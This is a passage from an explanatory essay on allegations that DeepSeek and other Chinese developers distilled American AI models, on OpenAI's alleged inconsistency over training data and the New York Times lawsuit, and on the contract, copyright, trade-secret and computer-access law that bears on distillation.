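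In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published 11 days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) puts DeepSeek's share at more than 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, aimed at reasoning and chain-of-thought data.

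A set of that size could still be useful, given how much a few thousand cold-start examples improved V3-Base. But the teacher model was Claude, and Anthropic says the companies broke Anthropic's own terms. The figures are evidence of how DeepSeek has acted toward American developers, but they don't show whether R1 contains anything of OpenAI's.

Some commentators have nonetheless treated the accusation against R1 as proven. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Mahmood (2026) asserted that DeepSeek used a "distillation attack" to create R1, and added that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve the model. But external data can mean competition questions or human-written text, and using either is not distillation. Just Security argued that the February disclosures made it "clear" that China's apparent efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone.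 Those disclosures were about later models and about Claude, so they cannot establish this for R1, though it may be true of Chinese developers in general.

The US government has also taken up the accusation. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, singled out China among foreign actors running distillation campaigns. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further and accused specific companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American frontier models, according to *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026). The agencies may have intelligence that the AI companies lack, so their accusation adds weight to the charge that DeepSeek took outputs without permission.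 But the accusation is about American models in general and does not identify R1 as the student or o1 as the teacher.

OpenAI made another public accusation later that month, against Moonshot rather than DeepSeek (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The most specific allegation about a DeepSeek model came in October 2026, when The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identified the DeepSeek model as an upgraded version of V4.1-Flash, launched on 17 October. The allegation resembles the original charge of copying from o1, but involves newer models from both companies. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek has been willing to train on OpenAI's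 outputs, which makes the suspicions about its conduct in 2024 somewhat more believable. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra long after DeepSeek had finished R1, so its outputs cannot have contributed to R1's reasoning.

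## Was OpenAI's complaint consistent with its own conduct, and did it have a legal basis?

After OpenAI complained about DeepSeek, critics quickly accused OpenAI of hypocrisy because it had trained its own models on other people's work without permission. That charge concerns whether OpenAI was well placed to object. It has no bearing on whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI suspected, and it doesn't settle whether doing so would have been wrong.

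### The charge of hypocrisy

404 Media found it "incredibly ironic" that OpenAI objected to the practices it had built its own business on. It wrote that OpenAI had taken data from "all of humankind" largely without authorization, and sometimes in breach of websites' terms of service. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Plagiarized Its Plagiarism Machine* added that OpenAI had once admitted ChatGPT could not exist without free access to copyrighted data.

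A month before R1 came out, Henderson and Lemley (2024) had already observed in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that AI companies train on content scraped from others and then write terms to stop others from doing the same to them.

AI companies mostly don't deny copying text to train their models, but argue that the law allows it. OpenAI is therefore accused of inconsistency, because it maintains against publishers that a developer may train on published text without the author's consent, but maintained in effect against DeepSeek that the supplier of a text may decide who trains on it. In March 2025, six weeks after its complaint about DeepSeek, OpenAI cited competition from China as a reason to exempt it from copyright limits on training (Meyer, 2025, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*).

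### The New York Times lawsuit

The best-known test of OpenAI's position is the lawsuit the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of articles to build their products. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* argues that training is a "transformative" use that does not substitute for the originals.

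In March 2025 Judge Sidney Stein narrowed the suit but rejected OpenAI's request to dismiss it (Allyn, 2025, *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*). On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the central questions without a trial. The news organizations counted 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Both counts could be right, because the first covers articles that went into the models and the second covers text the models produced.

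Recent rulings on fair use have differed. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that OpenAI relies on two California decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges treated training as fair use. The Times replies that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that the AI outputs competed with their work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* rejected a fair-use defence for a legal research tool, mainly because the developer was building a market substitute.

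On 6 November 2026, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, argued that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). As of mid-November, Stein had not ruled on fair use. A victory for OpenAI would establish that its training was lawful, but the company would still have to explain why it objects to others training on its outputs.

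### Can OpenAI explain the difference?

OpenAI's defenders can argue that distilling its models differs from scraping the web because it breaks a contract. Customers accept OpenAI's terms when they use its API, and those terms prohibit training competing models on the outputs, whereas developers who collect public web pages have usually made no agreement with the publishers.

Many websites also have terms that forbid automated collection. Henderson and Lemley report that most US courts hold visitors to a site's terms if the site gives them reasonable notice, for example with a conspicuous link. *Position* (2026) lists breach of such terms among the legal risks for AI developers. If OpenAI ignored terms like these, as 404 Media alleges, it did something close to what it suspected DeepSeek of doing. The two cases still differ in degree, because a customer who opens an account has agreed to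 the terms more clearly than a company whose software merely visits a page.

OpenAI has also signed deals with more than 20 publications and offers websites a way to block its crawlers. These steps make its position more consistent, but not fully so, because publishers have to opt out of OpenAI's training, while OpenAI expects competitors not to use its outputs without permission.

Another defence is that a rival who systematically queries one model is trying to reproduce a particular product, while a model trained on the web learns a little from each of millions of sources. Taking 10.8 million articles is also systematic, so the scale of the collection does not distinguish the two cases, but competition might. OpenAI could consistently hold that training on someone's work is acceptable unless the result replaces that work. R1 plainly competed with o1. But the Times says ChatGPT competes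 with its journalism, and if it is right, this defence also fails.

If anything, DeepSeek has the better case on payment. People who extracted data through OpenAI's API would ordinarily have paid for it, whereas The Times complains that OpenAI took its articles without paying.

OpenAI has a stronger case when it objects to deception. If people working for DeepSeek hid who they were or evaded limits on their accounts, that was wrong regardless of how OpenAI obtained its own data. It's less clear that training on the outputs would be wrong in itself. A developer that spends heavily on a model loses some of the benefit if a competitor can cheaply learn from its answers. But a ban on using those answers to build competing models protects the developer from competition as well as from copying. Henderson and Lemley call such provisions "noxious as a matter of public policy".

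### What OpenAI's terms forbid, and who owns the outputs

The terms that OpenAI published for API customers in November 2023 ban developing competing models, but customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models and build tools that classify data, provided they don't distribute those tools. The terms also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks" and trading in API keys. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which covers individual users of ChatGPT, has a similar ban on competing models and also prohibits automated extraction of outputs.

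Under both agreements, however, the customer owns the output. OpenAI transfers "all our right, title, and interest, if any", which covers only rights OpenAI has, and it probably has no copyright in the output.

US copyright law requires a human author. In March 2023 guidance, the Copyright Office said it would not register work that a machine produces without creative input from a person. It compared writing a prompt to instructing a commissioned artist, which usually does not make the customer an author. A person who adds enough original work can claim copyright in that contribution, but Henderson and Lemley point out that this gives the model's developer no copyright claim.

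A copyright claim against DeepSeek would therefore almost certainly fail. Distillation does not copy OpenAI's software either. Publishers such as the Times have a stronger copyright case against OpenAI than OpenAI has against DeepSeek, because people wrote their articles and copyright protects the wording, though not the facts reported.

### Contract, trade secrets and computer access

Breach of contract is the most natural claim, but OpenAI would have to prove that DeepSeek, or someone acting for it, had accepted its terms of use. Those terms bind only the people who agree to them, so DeepSeek would not be in breach merely because its training data included ChatGPT output collected from the public web.

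OpenAI would also have to show that its ban on competing models is enforceable. The federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley think that preemption could make it impossible to enforce contracts that restrict the copying of uncopyrighted text, and that antitrust law might defeat a ban on competition even without preemption.

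A later ruling helps OpenAI on preemption. Reddit sued Anthropic over content taken from its site, and a federal court in California held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's contract claim, according to Parker's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*. Anthropic lost that argument, but other AI companies could use the ruling against distillers. The ruling would not settle whether a ban on competing models is valid.

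Even a successful contract claim might recover little money. The 2023 terms limit each side's liability to what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, so OpenAI could recover no more than the accounts had spent on its API in that period unless it proved willful misconduct or another exception. The terms also send most disputes to private arbitration, although OpenAI can ask a court for an order to stop unauthorized use.

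Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that ordinary model outputs do not qualify, because anyone with an account can obtain them. He thinks the case would be different if distillers had extracted full, nonpublic chains of thought. Nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek extracted these from o1.

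Lawyers disagree about how far this protection extends. Michael Ng of the law firm Kobre & Kim says that AI companies are "not powerless" even when their outputs are widely accessible (Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026)). Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, told the New York Times that it was "not clear" whether distillation is illegal. Some scholars think it violates the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but courts have not explicitly ruled on this.

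The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers unauthorized access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether a person had entered parts of a system that were closed to them, regardless of their purpose. Breaking terms of service is therefore not usually enough to violate the act, but Sokhansanj thinks that using false accounts or proxies to get around a ban could be. In DeepSeek's case, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly blocked the suspected accounts in 2024. OpenAI would have a stronger claim if the same people returned under new identities, but neither company has said whether they did.

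OpenAI's terms specify California law, but American courts have little power over DeepSeek because its staff and assets are in China. OpenAI would need a Chinese court to enforce any award, or would have to find DeepSeek assets elsewhere. The US government has more options, including criminal charges and sanctions.

### Why nobody sued

On 3 February 2025, less than a week after the accusation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Tokyo that "we have no plans to sue DeepSeek right now" (AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says 'no plans' to sue China's DeepSeek* (2025)). He said OpenAI would continue to build great products instead. His wording left open the possibility of a later lawsuit, but OpenAI does not appear to have filed one.

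No other American AI company appears to have sued a Chinese developer over distillation either. Henderson and Lemley found in December 2024 that developers had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or a court order to enforce their terms. Companies have since made their accusations outside court. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba by letter, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

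OpenAI's failure to sue DeepSeek is weak evidence that its accusation was false, because the legal obstacles would also discourage a company with a true complaint. A lawsuit would have forced OpenAI to disclose evidence it had kept private. Winning could also have set a precedent that helped websites enforce their own terms against AI developers.

### China's reply and the US response

After American security agencies accused several Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless. The spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a "clear double standard". The spokesperson also promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses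 US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times.

There is good evidence that distillation is common. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, an OpenAI competitor, testified in 2026 that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" and acknowledged that xAI had done so to some extent with OpenAI's models. But a common practice can still break a contract. The ministry also claimed in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. If they distilled R1, the comparison with DeepSeek's alleged distillation is weak, because DeepSeek gave everyone permission to train on R1's outputs.

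American officials accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. According to *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026), the agencies' advisory calls it "legitimate and useful" in AI research but describes the Chinese companies' activities as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". In an April memorandum, the White House also distinguished legitimate distillation, which it considers vital to open models, from "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. So the officials object to large-scale unauthorized access.

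The accusation of a double standard is stronger when applied to training data. On 3 September, five days before the advisory, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI against the Times. Axios reported that the department's lawyers argued that the public benefit of training on millions of works offsets any competitive harm to publishers. DeepSeek could make a similar argument, since it gave R1 away for anyone to use. The government can answer that the brief concerned copyright, while the advisory concerned access to private services. Its legal positions are therefore compatible, but the government is still more tolerant of unlicensed training when American developers benefit.

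In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would go further by providing for sanctions. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions might work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation. He would prefer to let AI companies share information about fraudulent accounts without fear of antitrust action, and to prosecute people who evade access controls. He opposes giving developers new property rights in their models' outputs, because developers could then learn from everyone else while preventing others from learning from them.
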